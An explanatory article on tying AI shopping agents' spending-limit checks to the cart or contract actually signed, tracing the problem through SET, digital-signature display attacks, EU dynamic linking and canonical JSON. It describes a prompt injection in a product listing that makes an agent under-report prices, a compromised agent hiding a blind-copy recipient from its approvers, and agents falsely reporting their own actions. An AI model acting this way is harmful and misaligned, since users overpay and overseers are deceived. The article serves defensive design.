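# Binding an AI agent's spending check to the deal it actually signs

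## What a limit checker reads and what an agent signs

An AI shopping agent is a language model with tools to search shops, fill a cart and place an order for someone. Language models misread pages and sometimes follow instructions they should have ignored, so developers often don't rely on the model to enforce a spending limit. Instead, they use a *limit checker* (some engineers call it a validator), ordinary software outside the model that accepts or rejects a proposed deal against limits the user has set. This check can fail because the checker may compare the limit with a price the model reports, while what the user ends up owing depends on another record, such as the merchant's cart or the text of a contract. Binding the check to the deal means making sure that the agent signs the same terms the checker accepted.

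CBS News reported in *AI "agents" can do your shopping. Should you let them?* that the startup founder Sebastian Heyneman asked an agent to get him a speaking opportunity at the World Economic Forum in Davos. It got him one for $30,000, which he couldn't afford. Andrew Lee, whose company Tasklet makes the agent, told CBS that such problems can arise when a prompt contains conflicting instructions. A limit of a few thousand dollars, enforced in ordinary code, would have stopped that deal if the code had received the $30,000 price as input.

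### Who does what in an agent purchase

The user sets the limit and ultimately pays. The language model finds the product and proposes the deal, and the limit checker accepts or rejects it. The merchant keeps the cart and calculates its price, and a payment provider releases the money. Google's Agent Payments Protocol (AP2) divides the roles slightly differently. Its specification, *Agentic Payment Protocol (v0.2)*, splits the payment side between a credential provider, which supplies the payment credential, and the merchant's payment processor. It also adds a *trusted surface*, a screen with no language model behind it where the user gives consent. One company may play several of these roles. AP2 requires all validation to run in deterministic code, which always gives the same answer for the same input, and its designers count the agent itself as a potential attacker.

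A limit checker can be one line long. Amazon's cloud division, AWS, sells a service for writing them, and its *Understanding Cedar policies* gives the example of a refund tool that only the user John may operate, for refunds of $500 or less. The rule, written in AWS's policy language Cedar, allows John's call when `context.input.amount < 500`. This refuses a refund of exactly $500, which the written requirement allows. The service intercepts each call at a gateway outside the agent's code, so the model can't bypass the rule. But `context.input` holds only the parameters of the tool call, which the agent supplies, and AWS gives the rule no other context apart from a separate guardrail feature.

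Checking the amount in a call works for a refund because the same call pays out that amount. In a purchase, the merchant sets the total, so the amount the checker reads may differ from the amount charged. Negotiated contracts have the same problem. The procurement design in *Parallelism or Concession?* (2026) lets language agents propose offers to several sellers while an execution layer validates every proposed action before sending it. Such a layer can enforce a price cap on an offer, but the cap doesn't settle what a seller's contract adds in its later clauses.

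### Hashes and signatures

A cryptographic hash is a short fingerprint of some data. SHA-256, for example, turns any sequence of bytes into 256 bits. The same input always gives the same output, changing one character gives a completely different output, and nobody knows a practical way to find two inputs with the same output. Two computers can therefore check whether they hold the same cart by comparing hashes, provided they would both write out the same cart as exactly the same bytes. Engineers call writing data in such a standard form canonicalization.

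A digital signature uses a pair of keys. The signer keeps the private key secret and gives out the public key. Signing software combines the private key with the message, or more often with its hash, to produce a value that anyone can check with the public key. If the message changes afterwards, the check fails. A valid signature therefore shows that a particular key signed particular bytes, but not that the key's owner read them or would have approved them.

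When an AI agent makes a purchase, the agent may hold the signing key instead of a person. In AP2's autonomous mode, as *Beyond the Mandate* (2026) describes it, the user first approves constraints, then the shopping agent communicates with the merchant, assembles a cart, builds the final authorizations and signs them with its own key. Nobody looks at the finished cart before the order is placed. The user's only remaining control is the check against the constraints, so it matters which bytes the check runs on.

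### A $480 laptop that costs $540

Suppose a user wants a laptop and sets a limit of $500. The agent finds one at $480 and passes that price to the limit checker, which compares it with the limit and approves. But the merchant's cart also includes a $36 warranty and $24 for shipping, which bring the total to $540. The agent confirms the purchase by sending the cart number, and the user owes the full amount.

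The checker correctly found that 480 is less than 500. Given the merchant's cart, the same checker with the same rule would read 540 and reject the deal. The only difference is where the number came from. The price, payee and quantity that a model hands to a checker are *reported parameters*, and the cart that fixes what the user will owe is the *authoritative object*. The wrong-source failure is checking the reported parameters but signing the authoritative object.

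Confirming by number is how real checkout interfaces work. In the Agentic Commerce Protocol's *Checkout* interface, designed for purchases through ChatGPT, the required contents of the final call are a session number and the payment data. The Universal Commerce Protocol's *Checkout Capability*, a rival standard, has a `complete_checkout` call whose sample request carries a cart number and payment details and no price. The sample is signed, too. Its signature covers a SHA-256 hash of the request body, and the body refers to the cart only as `checkout_abc123`. That signature would verify equally well for a cart of $480, $540 or $5,400, since none of those amounts is among the bytes it covers. (AP2 can run on top of this protocol and adds a hash of the checkout itself.)

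If a call contains a cart number but no price, the limit checker has nothing to compare with the $500 limit, so it can only approve all such calls or refuse them all. Adding a `price` field for the model to fill in would let the checker apply the limit, but the check would then depend on the model reporting the price correctly.

A better fix is for the checker to look up the cart. The Agentic Commerce Protocol has a retrieval call that returns the latest authoritative state of a session, and its *Getting started for Sellers* makes the merchant responsible for calculating every amount, including discounts, taxes and shipping. The returned record has separate entries for subtotal, fulfillment, tax, fee, tip and total, so a rule that reads the laptop's unit price instead of the total still makes the original mistake, even though the data is better. Shopify's *Carts and checkout for agents* separates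 a cart, which is for adding and removing things while the buyer is still shopping, from a checkout session, which developers should create when final values matter. The checker should use the checkout session.

Who looks up the cart also matters. If the model fetches it and copies the total into the checker's input, the total is a reported parameter again. Even an exact copy of the merchant's reply may lack proof of origin, because the Universal Commerce Protocol makes signatures on cart-retrieval replies optional. So the checker either fetches the cart over its own connection or requires a *merchant-signed cart*, a record of items, prices and total with a merchant's signature that becomes invalid if the agent alters the record.

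Whether a request is approved can depend on where its description comes from. In *Approve What, Exactly?*, Kodathala, Pollishetty and Cargill (2026) tested a compromised agent whose task was to email a report to the user's boss. The agent added a blind copy to an address it controlled and left the copy out of its description. Fifteen language models acted as automated approvers. All 15 approved the request when they saw the agent's description, and all 15 refused it when they saw a card that trusted software had generated from the actual call. The attack was identical in both conditions, though the experiment covered only one scenario and used models rather than people as judges.

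### How the model's report goes wrong

When an agent gets a price wrong, often no attack is involved. *AgenticShop* (2026) tested eight systems, including ChatGPT Search and Claude Sonnet 4 with search, on finding products that suited a particular shopper. About 70% of the price failures were recommendations over budget. The paper suggests that this happens because web prices vary between product variants and purchase options, and because the systems have trouble adding up base price, shipping, taxes and discounts from different parts of a site. Promotional content also distracted browsing agents, which then collected wrong product information. Those are 2025 models, and newer ones are surely better at reading a page, but *ComboShoppingBench* (August 2026) still found that keeping track of constraints across a whole basket was a key bottleneck.

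Units are another source of error. The Agentic Commerce Protocol expresses amounts in the currency's smallest unit, so headphones at $79.99 appear as 7999 and the laptop cart's total would appear as 54000. If a developer writes the $500 limit as 50000 and the model reports the price in dollars, as 540, the check passes, and it would pass for any price up to nearly $50,000. Yen have no smaller unit in this scheme, so 100 means ¥100, and a program that divides every amount by 100 makes yen prices look a hundred times too low.

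The limit itself can also be wrong. In one case in *ReflectPO* (2026), an agent sets a budget equivalent to 20,000 RMB through a tool that expects dollars, and corrects the entry to the converted amount, $2,857.14. If 20,000 had stayed in the dollar field, the limit would have been seven times too high, and reading the merchant's cart perfectly wouldn't have helped. The user's limit needs to reach the checker by a route that doesn't let the model change it.

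Models also misreport what they have done. *Babysitting AI Agents* (2026) classified user reports of agents going wrong. In 679 of them (10.3%), an agent gave a false account of its own actions, such as claiming to have updated a file it never touched. Because these are all complaints, the figure doesn't show how often this happens in general. Still, the reports make an agent's confirmation of the total a poor basis for a spending check.

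Some shops try to keep buyers from noticing the full total, and adding a charge like the $36 warranty is a familiar way to do it. *DECEPTICON* (2025) describes "sneak into basket", where a site adds items the buyer never asked for, and hidden costs, which appear only in the last stages of a purchase. *Investigating the Impact of Dark Patterns on LLM-Based Web Agents* (2025) gives the example of a shop that adds services to a cart, hoping the customer will pay without noticing. *Dark Patterns Meet GUI Agents* (2025) used a test shop that added an extra product during checkout without clear notice. Human and agent buyers passed only if they noticed the item and removed it. An agent that relies on the product page price will report $480 in good faith, leaving out anything added later.

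A determined attacker can target the agent's report directly. *Prompt injection* is text in material an agent reads that changes what the agent does, against its user's wishes. It works because a language model receives its user's instructions and the contents of a web page as one stream of text and can't reliably tell them apart. In the laptop case, a product description could tell shopping assistants to give budget tools only the base price. If the model complies, it reports $480 and the checker approves, without the attacker breaking into the checker or stealing a key. Payment agents are vulnerable to this kind of manipulation. In the "Branded Whisper" attack from *Signing the Transaction but Not the Decision* (2026), the agent ends up with a signed cart that differs from the product listing.

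A checker that reads the cart directly avoids nearly all of these problems, at least for the total. It never uses the model's number, so it doesn't matter whether the model made a mistake or was under attack.

### When the cart changes after the check

Suppose the checker does read the cart. The agent has chosen store pickup for the laptop and the cart has no warranty, so the total is $480 and the checker rightly approves it. Before confirming, the agent switches to home delivery for $24, and the merchant's checkout page adds the $36 warranty. The cart number does not change. The agent sends it, and the user owes $540 again.

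Security engineers call the interval between checking an object and using it the *time-of-check to time-of-use gap*. If a deal changes in that interval, the checker has read the right source correctly, but its copy is out of date when the agent signs. This, too, can happen without an attack. In the Universal Commerce Protocol's sample exchange, a pair of jeans with standard shipping costs $55. The agent then picks express shipping, and the total rises to $60 while the cart number stays the same. In another sample, the merchant cuts an order from 100 units to the 12 in stock.

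Lilienthal and Hong (2025), in *Mind the Gap*, were the first to study this gap in language-model agents, using a benchmark of 66 everyday tasks. They tried three defenses: rewriting prompts, monitoring the state of the checked object, and combining the check and the action in a single tool. Together, these reduced the share of vulnerable runs only from 12% to 8%. The subject has had little attention since. *The Balkanization of Execution-Security Research for AI Coding Agents* (2026) counted two papers in the category, one of which found the same race condition in ten open-source browser agents.

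Reading the cart again just before confirming shortens the gap but doesn't close it. A hash can close it. The checker computes the hash of the cart it approved, and the agent's signed confirmation must include that hash along with the cart number. When the confirmation arrives, the merchant hashes the cart it is about to charge for. If the warranty was added after the check, the two hashes differ and the merchant refuses the order. This works only if the merchant compares the hashes, which AP2 requires it to do.

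The same arrangement catches the wrong-source failure if the checker takes the price from the same bytes that it hashes. If the checker approved a record containing only "laptop, $480", its hash can't match that of the three-line cart, so the order fails. But if the checker hashed the merchant's cart and compared the *model's* price with the limit, the hashes would match and the user would still pay $540.

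### When the cart is accurate and the laptop is wrong

In the last variation, the cart has one line, a laptop at $480 with free delivery. The checker reads the cart directly, and the cart doesn't change afterwards. But the laptop is refurbished and has 8 GB of memory, while the listing the agent read described a new one with 16 GB. Every hash matches because every party holds the same cart, and every signature verifies, so the user buys the wrong computer even though the purchase is within the limit.

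An honest listing can lead to much the same result. *RAILS* (2026) describes a hypothetical agent that may spend up to $60 at approved merchants and buys a charger for $45. The credentials validate and the merchant ships exactly what the agent ordered, but the agent ordered the wrong variant. The proposed clearing system records that the agent followed its policy but failed at its task. The fault here is in the agent's choice rather than in the text that informed it, as in the laptop case, but a hash of the cart doesn't help in either case. *Get In, Decide, Prove* (2026) makes the general point that agent payment protocols produce strong evidence of the facts they sign, but those facts don't include whether the cart matched what the person asked for.

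*Signing the Transaction but Not the Decision* proposes saving the listing as the agent saw it and hashing it along with the cart, so that software can reject a cart whose item or price differs from the listing. This helps a little. It would catch the refurbished laptop if the cart identified it as a different product. But if the merchant put the same false specification in both the listing and the cart, the records would match, and the buyer would not discover the problem until the laptop arrived.

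## 1996 to 2019: signing what the screen shows

Engineers were tying payments to exact orders long before AI agents could shop. In February 1996, Visa and MasterCard called for a security standard for card payments on the internet, which became Secure Electronic Transaction (SET). The merchant needs to see the order but not the card number, while the bank needs the card details but shouldn't know what the customer bought.

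If a customer signs the order and the payment instruction separately, both signatures can be genuine without showing which order the payment was for. Stallings (2000), in *The SET Standard & E-Commerce*, explains how a merchant could exploit this. The merchant keeps the signed order and passes the signed payment instruction to the bank. If the merchant also holds another signed order from the same customer, it can claim that the payment was for that one. Suppose the customer pays $480 for a new laptop, and the merchant still has last year's signed order for a refurbished one. The merchant could ship a refurbished laptop and produce the old order as proof.

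### One signature over two hashes

SET prevents this with a *dual signature*. The customer's software hashes the payment information and the order information separately, joins the two hashes, hashes the result, and signs that last hash:

$$DS = \mathrm{Sign}_{C}\big(H(H(PI)\,\|\,H(OI))\big)$$

Here PI is the payment information, OI is the order information, H is the hash function, the double bar joins two values end to end, and Sign with a subscript C means signing with the customer's private key.

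The merchant receives the full order information, a hash of the payment information, and the dual signature. It hashes the order information, joins the two hashes, hashes the result, and uses the customer's public key to check that the signature covers this final hash. The bank does the same with the full payment information and a hash of the order information. Each can confirm that the customer signed that particular order and payment information together, though each has read only one of them.

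The merchant could attach last year's order to this year's payment only if the two orders had the same hash. Stallings called finding two such orders infeasible with SHA-1, the hash function SET used. But in 2017 researchers produced two different files with the same SHA-1 hash, and a merchant who writes the order form could in principle prepare such a pair in advance. A similar design today would use SHA-256.

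Bella, Massacci and Paulson (2002) show in *The Verification of an Industrial Payment Protocol* that SET's order information contains a transaction number, some random values, and a hash of the order description together with the purchase amount, but no list of the goods. The customer's software puts the same hash into the payment information, next to the amount and the merchant's name. The merchant computes a hash from its own record of the order and sends it to the payment gateway, which authorizes transactions. The gateway compares the two hashes.

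Applied to the $480 laptop from the previous section, this works nicely. The customer's software hashes "laptop, $480". The merchant's record has a laptop, a warranty and shipping for $540, so its hash is different, and the gateway refuses the payment without ever learning what was for sale. (AP2 does something similar with a checkout hash that its purchase and payment authorizations share.)

The gateway could still discover what was ordered, at least in the simplified protocol that Bella and colleagues set out. It knows the merchant and the amount, so it could hash every product description in the merchant's catalogue with that amount until one matched. Mixing a secret random value into the order hash prevents this.

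The two biggest card companies backed the protocol. Bella and colleagues checked its purchase phase with Isabelle, a program for verifying mathematical proofs, after condensing more than 1,000 pages of documentation. They proved that card details stay secret unless the customer has sent them to a compromised gateway, and that the parties can confirm most details of a transaction. But one proof failed because the customer signs nothing that names the gateway. A dishonest gateway could decrypt the payment details and give them to a dishonest merchant, who could repackage them for an honest gateway. The honest gateway couldn't tell that the customer had never meant to deal with it. The researchers didn't expect to see this attack in practice, since a dishonest gateway could make more money from other crimes. Adding the gateway's identity to the signed payment data would fix the flaw.

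SET also did not cover the shopping itself. The customer and merchant agreed on the goods and the price, however they liked, before the first SET message. The customer's software then hashed an order description, and the customer had to trust that this was the same description shown on the screen.

SET never caught on. In *On your mark, get SET, wait!*, Roberts (1998) saw a business case for it but called it cumbersome and slow to arrive. Two years later, Stallings still thought it was about to become the standard way to pay by card online. Each cardholder had to install special software and obtain a certificate, a signed file confirming that a public key belongs to its holder. Most shops already used SSL, which encrypts the connection without requiring the customer to sign anything.

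### What you see is what you sign

Landrock and Pedersen (1998) named the gap between the screen and the signed data in *WYSIWYS?*, which asked whether "what you see is what you sign" holds for digital signatures. *What is WYSIWYS?*, from Cryptomathic, the company that Landrock founded, defines the term as the ability to demonstrate that what the signer reads on the screen is authentic and that the signer can sign a document only if nobody has tampered with it.

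Taken literally, "what you see is what you sign" is false. A computer signs bits, which nobody ever sees, as Lioy, Ramunno and colleagues point out in *Motivations for a theoretical approach to WYSIWYS*. A person sees one possible representation of those bits, drawn by a program. The principle can hold only if that program draws the bits faithfully and everyone who later relies on the signature sees them drawn the same way.

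A limit checker doesn't need a screen, but it does need a guarantee that what it checks is what gets signed. Under the XML Signature standard of 2002, which covers signatures on structured text files, people should sign only what they see. An "automated mechanism" that relies on a signature should likewise work from the data as transformed and signed, rather than from the version before transformation, which includes canonicalization. *Dynamic content attacks on digital signatures*, by Alsaid and Mitchell, quotes this passage. A limit checker that relies on the model's reported price breaks this rule, however good the signature is.

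### Malware, macros and fonts

*Protecting the Creation of Digital Signatures with Trusted Computing Platform Technology*, by Spalka, Cremers and Langweg, starts from the premise that a sensible attacker who can't break the mathematics of a signature will attack the computer that makes it. The paper focuses on Trojan horses, which are malicious programs disguised as useful ones. In a typical setup, the user writes a document in one program and sends it to a second program for signing. The signing program shows the document again and then passes it to a smart card, which holds the private key and signs whatever it receives. A Trojan horse can alter the document inside the first program or on the way to the second, or it can attack the signing program itself or the driver that communicates with the card.

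Spalka and colleagues found that nearly all the commercial products they surveyed had no protection against malicious programs on the same computer. Basic attacks worked against one presumed market leader. When asked about this, the company replied that users were responsible for not running untrustworthy programs.

Even on a clean computer, a document can look different to the person who signs it and the person who later reads it. *Digital Signatures and Electronic Documents* (Kain, Smith and Asokan, 2002) examined documents whose visible contents change while the signature stays valid. According to Alsaid and Mitchell, the paper's examples included Word, Excel, PDF and web files. Whoever writes the document can embed a macro, a small program that runs when someone opens the file. A contract could then show a price of €480 until the end of the month and €540 afterwards. The file's bytes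 stay the same, so the signature still verifies after the price changes.

Jøsang and co-authors showed in 2002 that an attacker doesn't need a program inside the file. According to Alsaid and Mitchell, the 2002 work used font substitution to give the same document different meanings on different computers. A font matches character codes to shapes. If a font on one machine draws the code for 4 as a 9, a signed price of 480 appears there as 980. The hash covers the character codes but not the shapes.

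The problem persisted after these early papers. *Oops... Code Execution and Content Spoofing* (2022) cites several studies in which researchers changed the content displayed in signed PDF files without invalidating the signatures. It also presents three new signature forgery attacks on OpenDocument, the format used by several free office programs.

The simplest remedies give up features. A signing program can disable active content, but then some documents stop working. It can accept only plain text, or it can sign a picture of the document. A picture ensures that everyone sees the same thing, but the file is bigger and nobody can edit the document. A picture would also be a poor input for a limit checker, which would have to read the total from the pixels.

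Alsaid and Mitchell proposed that the program that created a document should also produce a static version of it for signing, and then described an attack on their own scheme. An attacker takes a Word file containing a macro and renames it so that it ends in .txt. The signing program sends it to a text editor, which doesn't remove macros and returns the file unchanged, so the user signs it. The attacker then restores the original ending, and the macro runs when the recipient opens the file. As with SET's missing gateway, the signature didn't cover a detail that affected the meaning of the data. The remedy is to sign the file name too.

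They also noticed that malicious code could change a document after the user viewed it but before the program signed it, which is the time-of-check to time-of-use gap again. They suggested viewing and signing in a single application. This leaves less opportunity to change the document, but does not protect a computer that an attacker already controls.

### A separate screen for signing

If the computer may be displaying the wrong text, the signer needs another screen. Spalka and colleagues describe a device with its own small display, a smart card reader and a certified circuit board. The computer sends the document to the device, which displays what it received. The document goes to the card only after the signer checks the text there and confirms. Malware on the computer can still change the document, but the change shows up on a screen that the malware doesn't control.

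The estimated price was just under €5,000 per device, more than most personal computers cost. The device could display only a few file formats and could not play sound or video. A document might look different on it than on the computer where the user wrote it, and the recipient might need the same device or matching software to see what the signer saw. Updates were expensive to distribute. The user also had to read everything a second time, so Spalka and colleagues called a lazy user the weakest component of the system.

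*Providing authentication to messages signed with a smart card in hostile environments* (Stabell-Kulø, Arild and Myrvang, 1999) uses a trusted server instead of a second screen. The server checks which data the card has signed, encrypts that data and sends it back to the user through the untrusted computer. The user decrypts it by hand, with a substitution table and a one-time pad (a list of secret random values, each used once), and releases the signature if the text is right. Spalka and colleagues put the decryption speed at 15 characters a minute for a computer science student and 7.5 for anyone else. At the slower speed, decrypting "480 EUR to Laptop Shop" takes about three minutes.

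Spalka and colleagues preferred to make the ordinary computer more trustworthy. In their design, a tamper-resistant chip checks the startup software, which checks the operating system, which checks the programs involved in signing. These checks show that nobody has modified those components since the manufacturer shipped them, but not that the manufacturer's own software is trustworthy. They also wanted users to save a document normally, without clicking "sign" in the program where they wrote it, so that a Trojan horse couldn't identify the files worth altering. The saved file then goes into storage that allows no further changes. Hiding the intent to sign would help little at a checkout, where it's obvious that the buyer is about to pay.

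Some researchers focused on formats that software can display reliably. Scheibelhofer's *What You See Is What You Sign* dealt with trustworthy display of XML documents. Jøsang and Alfayyadh's *Robust WYSIWYS* (2008) argued that signing on a general-purpose computer is untrustworthy in principle, because it is extremely hard to tell whether anyone has tampered with the machine. The paper's method applies directly only to plain ASCII text, and more complex formatting needs a specially defined layout language.

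That is a severe restriction for a long contract. A payment is easier because an amount and a payee fit on one line of plain text. Even so, a trusted screen only helps if it shows something its reader can understand, and cryptocurrency wallets were still failing at that in 2025.

### The amount and the payee

European law made this short version compulsory for most online payments. The EU's second Payment Services Directive requires *strong customer authentication*, meaning that payers prove their identity with at least two independent elements, such as a phone they own and a fingerprint. For remote payments, the authentication must also be tied to the specific transaction. This is called *dynamic linking*, and Article 5 of Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2018/389, which has applied since September 2019, sets out how it must be done.

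The payment provider must make the payer aware of the amount and the payee, and generate an authentication code specific to both. The code it later accepts must match the amount and payee that the payer agreed to, and a change to either makes the code invalid. The provider must also protect the amount, the payee and the information on the payer's screen throughout the process, so the law covers what the payer sees as well as the code. For phones and other multipurpose devices, Article 9 requires separate secure environments within the device, which is much cheaper than a €5,000 signing terminal.

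The regulation leaves the cryptography to the provider. One possible scheme works like this, with the laptop priced in euros. The shop requests €480, and the bank's app shows "€480.00 to Laptop Shop". The user approves with a fingerprint. The app holds a secret key *k* that it shares with the bank, and uses it to compute a message authentication code, a kind of hash that only someone with the key can produce:

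$$code = \mathrm{MAC}_k(\text{480.00 EUR} \,\|\, \text{Laptop Shop} \,\|\, n)$$

The bank uses the number *n* only once, so nobody can replay the code for a second purchase. Suppose the shop adds the warranty and shipping and submits a charge of €540 with the same code. The bank recomputes the code with 540.00 in place of 480.00 and gets a different value, so it refuses the charge. The shop can't compute a valid code because it doesn't have the key. It has to send a new request, and this time the app shows €540.00.

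That calculation leaves out the goods. If the shop swaps the new laptop for a refurbished one at €480, the amount and the payee are the same and the code remains valid. The shop could also substitute a €444 laptop and a €36 warranty. The calculation also omits quantity, delivery date, return terms and any clause that turns a single purchase into a subscription. SET's order hash covered the order description, so in this respect dynamic linking protects less of the deal than SET did, even though SET failed and dynamic linking succeeded. But a bank can enforce dynamic linking without getting every shop to describe its goods in a standard form.

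### When the buyer is an agent

Dynamic linking works well with an agent that prepares a purchase and leaves the last step to its user. If the agent reports €480 but the shop requests €540, the bank's app shows the user €540, and the user can refuse. In effect, the user checks the spending limit against an amount that the model can't edit.

Article 5 applies less easily to an agent that pays while its user is asleep, because it assumes a payer who knows the amount and the payee. An instruction to spend up to €500 on a laptop at any reputable shop contains neither an exact amount nor a payee, so approving it can't by itself produce the kind of code the article describes.

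Two special cases in the article come closer. When the final price of a card payment is still unknown, the payer can consent to the shop blocking an exact sum, and the code is specific to that sum. A user could approve a €500 block at one named shop and let the agent choose a laptop there. A €540 charge would exceed the approved amount. The article also allows one code for a batch of payments, but the code has to be specific to the total and the payees, so the agent would need to finish shopping before the code was generated.

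Otherwise, a bank has to rely on an exemption, and there may be no code. The regulation exempts some payments of up to €30, payments to recipients on the payer's own trusted list, and repeated payments of the same amount to the same payee. Providers with very low fraud rates may also skip authentication for payments of up to €500 that they judge low-risk. The €480 laptop could qualify and the €540 one could not, but this ceiling is based on fraud risk, not the user's budget. Under European Banking Authority guidance, the authentication requirement also doesn't cover charges that a merchant initiates, such as a monthly subscription fee, provided that the customer authenticated when setting up the arrangement. A shopping agent acts for the buyer, so its purchases are hard to classify as merchant-initiated.

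Neither the 2018 regulation nor the replacement that the European Commission proposed in June 2023 has a separate category for payments that a buyer's software starts. The replacement, the proposed Payment Services Regulation, keeps the link to a specific amount and payee. It also writes the treatment of merchant-initiated payments into law and requires strong authentication when the customer sets up the mandate. Parliament and Council reached a provisional agreement on it in November 2025, but the 2018 rules still apply until it takes effect. For now, a European bank that wants to support autonomous agents has to fit each purchase into a category that legislators wrote for a person at a screen or for a merchant with a standing mandate.

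## 1996 to 2020: a whole deal as one hashed document

A code tied to an amount and a payee leaves out the other terms of the deal, which in some deals are nearly all of them. Ian Grigg and Gary Howland met this problem in the mid-1990s while building Ricardo, a system for trading bonds over the internet. Each payment instruction had to identify what was changing hands, and existing systems did this with numbers. The first real currency on eCash, an early form of digital money, was number 4, reportedly because test currencies had taken 0 to 3. In *The Ricardian Contract* (2004), Grigg argues that neither a number nor a short list of fields can describe a bond. A bond must state, for example, what happens if another company takes over the issuer, and such clauses are mostly legal prose.

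Grigg first tried to turn the prose into a database. He recalls in *Why the Ricardian Contract Came About* that every new bond altered the wording of earlier ones, and that he didn't want to be the expert witness explaining to a court why the computer version contradicted the legal one. So he left the prose alone and marked about ten values in it for software to extract.

### The Ricardian contract

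The result was the *Ricardian contract*, a single text file that an issuer offers to the holders of a bond or currency. People can read it and programs can parse it, and it contains the issuer's signature and public keys. Most of the file is ordinary legal English. A few lines are for software, such as `issue_type = currency` and `unit_power = 4`, which gives the currency four decimal places.

Anyone can hash the file, and the hash serves as the contract's name. Ricardo's signed payments, receipts and balances all include it. If the issuer later edits the contract to promise less, the edited file has a new hash, while every user's records still contain the old one. Users can therefore detect what Grigg calls "frog-boiling", the gradual rewriting of terms by the stronger party. SET's order hash worked similarly but covered only a description and an amount.

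By 2004 the form had been used for about 20 financial instruments. Claims involving it had gone before a court in Anguilla and then to arbitration, and Grigg says, on what he calls anecdotal evidence, that referring to the contract resolved each one without much fuss. He also raised some of the main objections himself, including whether the file is legally a contract and when the user accepted it. People can't read a contract from its hash, so the user's software has to store the full text, and Grigg argues that users can therefore be presumed to have it. But having a file on a computer is weak evidence of agreeing to it. The EOS blockchain later tied its users to a Ricardian agreement, and a key difficulty was showing that they had entered into it.

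Another problem with this design is that a limit checker can read the ten marked values but not the prose around them, where a clause might add a charge that none of the values include. The hash protects the clause and the values equally.

The original form also suited one issuer with many holders, who didn't sign anything. OpenBazaar, a system for purchases between users, adapted it for two-sided deals. The vendor's invitation, the shopper's offer, the vendor's acceptance and the delivery each became a signed contract that included the one before it. The contracts were in JSON, a text format many web services use to exchange data as name-value pairs.

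### Two texts, one hash

Different programs can write the same JSON data in different ways. Here is part of an order for 200 café chairs at $47.50 each:

```
{
  "unit_price_cents": 4750,
  "quantity": 200,
  "item": "Caf\u00e9 chair"
}
```

Another program might write it like this:

```
{"item": "Café chair", "quantity": 2.0e2, "unit_price_cents": 4750.0}
```

The order is the same, since `\u00e9` is a code for é and `2.0e2` is scientific notation for 200. But the bytes differ, so the hashes do too. A buyer and a seller who each hashed their own copy would conclude that they had different deals.

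The JSON Canonicalization Scheme, published in 2020 as RFC 8785, solves this. It isn't a formal internet standard, but some agent payment protocols now require it. Rundgren, Jordan and Erdtman, in *JSON Canonicalization Scheme (JCS)*, set out rules that amount to six steps:

1. Parse the text, and stop if an object contains the same name twice or the text contains invalid Unicode.
2. Drop the whitespace between elements. Spaces inside a string stay.
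3. Write strings with as few escape codes as possible. `\u00e9` becomes é, but quotation marks, backslashes and control characters such as line breaks each have a fixed escape.
4. Write numbers the way JavaScript does, so `2.0e2` becomes `200` and `4750.0` becomes `4750`.
5. Sort the names in every object, including objects inside other objects, by the numeric codes of their characters. Lists keep their order.
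6. Encode the result as UTF-8, the usual way of turning characters into bytes.

Both versions of the chair order then become:

```
{"item":"Café chair","quantity":200,"unit_price_cents":4750}
```

A simpler approach, used in the JSON Web Signature standard, is to encode the original bytes as one block of letters and digits and sign that block, so nobody has to agree on key order. Rundgren and colleagues prefer canonicalization because the signed data remains ordinary JSON, which is easier to log and document.

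### Where hashes differ, and where they match but shouldn't

The scheme fixes how software writes data down, but the parties still have to agree in advance on what the data contains, including which fields are required and whether null is allowed. Suppose an offer has no expiry date. One program leaves the field out and another writes `"expires":null`. A person would read these the same way, but the scheme keeps the null, so the hashes differ and a legitimate order fails.

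Prices can go wrong in a similar way. A program can store $47.50 as the number 47.5, the string "47.50" or the integer 4750, and each gives a different hash. Ordinary decimal numbers are the worst choice because most software stores them as binary approximations, so 0.1 plus 0.2 comes to 0.30000000000000004. Rundgren and colleagues expect applications to avoid such numbers for money and to use strings where JSON's number type doesn't fit. Integer cents also work and stay exact up to about $90 trillion. But if both parties hash 4750 and one reads it as dollars, the hashes match and nobody notices the error. The field above is named `unit_price_cents` to prevent this.

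The text of a date can change when a program reads it and writes it out again. `2026-11-30T17:00:00Z` may come back as `2026-11-30T17:00:00.000Z`, which is the same moment but has a different hash. The software should keep the original string for hashing and convert a copy.

Duplicate names are more dangerous because some JSON parsers keep the first value and others keep the last. An offer could contain `"unit_price_cents":4750` and, further along, `"unit_price_cents":5250`. If both parties hash the raw text, their hashes match, even though the buyer's checker may read $47.50 while the seller's billing system reads $52.50. The canonicalization scheme forbids duplicates, but a parser can discard one of the values before the canonicalizer runs, so the parser itself has to reject the text.

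Text that looks identical can also have different hashes. Unicode can represent é as one character or as an e followed by a combining accent, and the scheme deliberately leaves both forms as they are. Two orders for café chairs could therefore look the same but not match, though this would only cause a failed order. A dishonest company could also commit fraud by imitating a real supplier's name with a Cyrillic а, which looks just like a Latin a. Buyer and seller would hash the same bytes, the signatures would verify, and the money would go to the impostor. It's safer to identify companies and products by codes made only of unaccented Latin letters and digits.

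### A deal object for 200 chairs

Suppose a café chain's agent negotiates the whole purchase with a furniture supplier. The chain wants 200 chairs at $47.50, delivery costs $380, and the chain has set a limit of $10,000. A *canonical deal object* puts all the terms in one structured record with fixed rules for writing it, so that every party computes the same hash. It could look like this, with line breaks added and the terms hash shortened from its full 64 digits:

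```
{
  "buyer": "REG-20417",
  "currency": "USD",
  "deal_id": "c41f-7720-93ab",
  "expires": "2026-11-30T17:00:00Z",
  "fees": [{"amount_cents": 38000, "type": "delivery"}],
  "item": "CHAIR-0417-OAK",
  "quantity": 200,
  "seller": "REG-88035",
  "terms": [{"sha256": "9b1f...", "title": "Conditions of sale"}],
  "total_cents": 988000,
  "unit_price_cents": 4750
}
```

The limit checker first recalculates the total. 200 times 4,750 plus 38,000 is 988,000 cents, or $9,880. If the total field contained anything else, the checker would reject the deal, because a hash protects a wrong sum just as well as a right one. It then compares $9,880 with the limit and hashes the same object it has just read. Leaving a field out causes trouble:

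| Missing field | What can go wrong |
|---|---|
| `buyer` or `seller` | Another company can claim to be a party to the deal. |
| `item` | The supplier can send a cheaper chair. |
| `quantity` | The supplier can ship 300 chairs and bill for them at the agreed price. |
| `unit_price_cents` | Nobody can work out what a partial delivery should cost. |
| `currency` | The total could be in US or Canadian dollars. |
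| `fees` | The checker can't tell a delivery charge from a mistake in the total. |
| `total_cents` | The two sides may round or add fees differently and arrive at different bills. |
| `expires` | One side can accept a months-old offer after prices have moved. |
| `deal_id` | The supplier can submit the same signed order twice and bill for 400 chairs. |

The unique number only prevents a second bill if the buyer's payment software remembers which numbers it has already paid.

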